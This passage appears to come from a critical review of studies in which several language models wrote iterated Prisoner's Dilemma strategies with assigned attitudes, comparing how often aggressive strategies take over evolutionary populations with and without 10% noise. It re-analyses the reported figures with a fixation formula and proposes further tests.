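Some of Claude's strategies may have punished errors for much longer than Tit for Tat does, though nobody has tested this explanation. Willis and colleagues observed that Claude's strategies often compare their own total score with the opponent's, while ChatGPT-4o's don't. One accidental defection puts the players 5 points apart, and a program that retaliates whenever it is behind could keep defecting long afterwards.

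Claude did much better under noise with the Prose prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that thinking about a real-world situation helped it allow for accidental defections. But its three attitudes also scored almost the same as one another with this prompt, so more similar behaviour may explain part of the improvement.

A tournament without noise may not reveal which strategies are fragile. When there are no errors, Tit for Tat scores the same as Grim Trigger, both against a copy of itself and against Always Defect. At 10% noise, two Tit for Tat players average almost one point more per round than two Grim Trigger players.

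### How often aggression takes over with noise

All three studies that used attitude-agents repeated their Moran processes with 10% noise. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggression took over, first from the balanced start and then from the biased one.

| Model | Runs per start | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | – | 33 → 67 | 33 → 67 | 33 → 67 |
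| ChatGPT-4o | 100 | 16 → 59 | 28 → 63 | 23 → 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 15 → 41 | 37 → 60 | 17 → 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 24 → 60 | 29 → 62 | 28 → 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 500 | 20 → 61 | 36 → 73 | 40 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 500 | 31 → 63 | 32 → 66 | 36 → 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 500 | 14 → 52 | 25 → 60 | 31 → 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 500 | 42 → 75 | 38 → 74 | 40 → 72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 500 | 44 → 77 | 29 → 58 | 31 → 67 |
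| Kimi K2.5 | 500 | 28 → 59 | 25 → 55 | 31 → 63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 500 | 35 → 72 | 35 → 66 | 41 → 80 |

Aggression took over more often with noise than without it in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The exception is ChatGPT-4o under the Default prompt from the biased start, where the rate fell from 66% to 59%. The averages for each study are:

| Study | Balanced start, without and with noise | Biased start, without and with noise |
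|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 13% → 23% | 46% → 57% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026 | 13% → 29% | 42% → 65% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026 | 13% → 35% | 42% → 68% |

Willis and colleagues propose that errors can mask aggression. When a player breaks a run of cooperation, its opponent can't be sure the defection was deliberate, as it could be if there were no errors. The opponent therefore has less reason to retaliate, and the player can get away with occasional attempts to exploit it.

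The averages don't show this, however. Without noise, aggression took over less often than it would by chance. Anything that brings the players' scores closer together will raise the takeover rate towards the neutral baseline, even if aggression is still at a disadvantage. The May study's averages, 29% and 65%, are still below their baselines of 33% and 67%.

### Weaker selection

Noise brings scores closer together even if no player changes its strategy. At 10% noise, the average score per round falls from 3 points to 2.89 for two Always Cooperate players and rises from 1 to 1.29 for two Always Defect players. The gap narrows further when cooperative players retaliate against each other's mistaken defections. The Moran process copies players in proportion to their scores, so chance has more influence on which players are copied when the relative differences are smaller.

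ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies are a good example because noise makes aggression a worse choice against some opponents:

| With 10% noise | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.52 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Cooperative | 1.69 | 2.62 | 2.57 |

Aggression was the best reply to an aggressive opponent when there was no noise. With noise, it scored lower than cooperation against all three attitudes, so it had no advantage at any starting share of the population.

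Aggression still has a good chance of taking over under the two-type fixation formula. The formula uses the cooperative score divided by the aggressive score, which falls from 1.17 with one aggressive player to 1.07 with eleven. Without noise, it fell from 1.37 to 0.84. The formula's denominator is 26.69, and its numerator is 5.09 for 4 aggressive players and 13.77 for 8, so aggression takes over in 19% of runs from 4 players and 52% from 8. It takes over in more than half of the runs from the biased start of 8 because it has to replace only four others and its disadvantage at each step is small.

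The formula makes similar predictions for the rest of the noisy scores that Willis and colleagues report. The next table counts neutral players as cooperative and again gives the balanced start before the biased one:

| Model and prompt | Predicted without noise | Predicted with noise | Observed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 18 → 58 | 19 → 52 | 16 → 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 18 → 49 | 26 → 58 | 28 → 63 |
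| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13 → 41 | 26 → 59 | 23 → 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 5 → 37 | 13 → 47 | 15 → 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 14 → 44 | 32 → 65 | 37 → 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 16 → 44 | 32 → 66 | 17 → 61 |

Eleven of the twelve noisy results are within two standard errors of the prediction. The other, Claude's 17% under the Prose prompt, is well below it. For the balanced start, the formula predicts that noise will raise aggressive takeovers from 14% to 25% on average, and the observed increase was from 13% to 23%. For the biased start, the predicted increase is from 46% to 58%, and the observed increase was from 46% to 57%.

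The scores therefore explain the whole average increase in this study, although aggression never scored more than cooperation against any of the three attitudes. It tied once, when Claude's Prose strategies played aggressive opponents. Noise may still have let more of an aggressive strategy's defections go unpunished, but not enough for it to outscore a cooperative one.

A higher score against cooperative opponents wouldn't be evidence of masking either. Noise raises Always Defect's score against Tit for Tat from 1.00 to 1.60 a round, even though Tit for Tat's rule is still to defect after every defection. The extra points come from errors that turn Tit for Tat's retaliation into cooperation, and from Tit for Tat copying Always Defect's accidental cooperation.

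### Results above the baseline

Weaker selection can raise aggression to the neutral baseline but not above it. A result clearly above the baseline therefore means aggressive players had an advantage for at least part of the process.

Several results in the later studies are too high to be chance. With 500 runs, the standard error at either baseline is about 2.1 percentage points. Of the 48 results with noise in the two studies by Zúñiga Bolívar, 14 are more than two standard errors above their baselines, and chance would produce about one. In the May study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 73% from the biased start under Refine, and 40% and 77% from the two starts under Prose. In the August study, for example, GLM-5.1 reached 80% under Prose, and Qwen3-Max reached 44% and 77% under Default. DeepSeek V4 Pro was above the baseline from both starts with all three prompts.

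In the May study, Zúñiga Bolívar writes that only two of the twelve biased results with noise exceed the baseline, but his table shows a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70% under Prose. This discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since 70% could easily be due to chance.

Noise seems to favour aggression for some models and prompts, but this may not be because it hides exploitation. In both of his studies, the models wrote a separate set of strategies for the noisy matches, so his comparisons change the strategies as well as adding errors. Willis and colleagues describe only one set of strategies for each model and prompt.

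The results for Qwen3-Max suggest that the new strategies mattered. Its noiseless Default strategies scored exactly what Always Defect and Tit for Tat would have scored. If those two played with 10% noise, the formula predicts that aggression would take over in 17% of runs from the balanced start and 54% from the biased one. If the cooperative strategies were Grim Trigger, which would have produced the same noiseless scores, the predictions would be close to the baselines of 33% and 67%. Aggression actually took over in 44% and 77% of runs, well above both sets of predictions. These rates are about what we would expect if aggressive players scored 8% more than the others in every mix.

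Models that knew about the noise may have written cooperative strategies that forgive too much. At 10% noise, a lone Always Defect player outscores a population of Generous Tit for Tat players if they forgive more than about 42% of defections. For example, when they forgive half, they average 2.81 points with one another, while Always Defect averages 3.01 against them. Masking is a narrower explanation, in which players defect at a rate low enough to be mistaken for cooperators whose moves were changed by errors. Always Defect does not disguise its defections in this way.

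The noisy head-to-head scores would help decide between these explanations, but Zúñiga Bolívar's papers report only the noiseless ones. Zúñiga Bolívar says in the August study that he has released the strategies and the tournament outputs, so other researchers could check whether aggressive strategies outscored cooperative ones and against which opponents. They could also separate the effect of the errors from the effect of rewriting the strategies by playing the original strategies with noise and the noise-aware strategies without it.

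A further test would be needed to detect masking, where a strategy passes off a deliberate defection as an accident. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*, treat telling the two apart as the central problem of the noisy game. A researcher could remove that problem by marking every error in the match history and having the models write strategies that use the marks. Errors would still change the payoffs, but masking would be impossible. If aggression then fell back to the baseline or below, masking probably caused the increase. If it stayed above the baseline, the cooperative strategies were probably too forgiving or bad at cooperating with one another.

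### Whether newer Claude models withstand noise better

Zúñiga Bolívar also asked whether newer models cope better with noise. He measured how much noise reduced cooperative takeovers from the balanced start, averaged over the three prompts. The drop was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

He calls the improvement suggestive but unconfirmed. The older model's figure comes from Willis and colleagues, who ran each condition only 100 times. He puts the standard error of the difference between the two models at about 7.8 points, so the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. He chose not to rerun Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 times because adding one experiment to settle this question would let the results guide the design. He could address that concern by announcing the rerun in advance and including ChatGPT-4o.

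OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. ChatGPT-4o lost 6 points and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 15, mostly because of a 28-point fall under the Refine prompt.

Another problem with the measure is that it ignores whether aggressive or neutral strategies replaced the cooperative ones. If we count aggressive takeovers instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From the balanced start, noise raised the rate of aggressive takeovers by an average of 17 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From the biased start, the increases were 28 and 12 points, and that 16-point gap is about twice the standard error that Zúñiga Bolívar uses. Without noise, aggressive strategies did badly against Sonnet 4.6's other strategies, taking over in only 12% of biased runs under the Default prompt. This explains part of the gap, because weaker selection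 had more room to raise the rate. But with noise, aggressive strategies also took over at least as often in Sonnet 4.6's populations from the biased start, in 60% to 64% of runs, compared with 41% to 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
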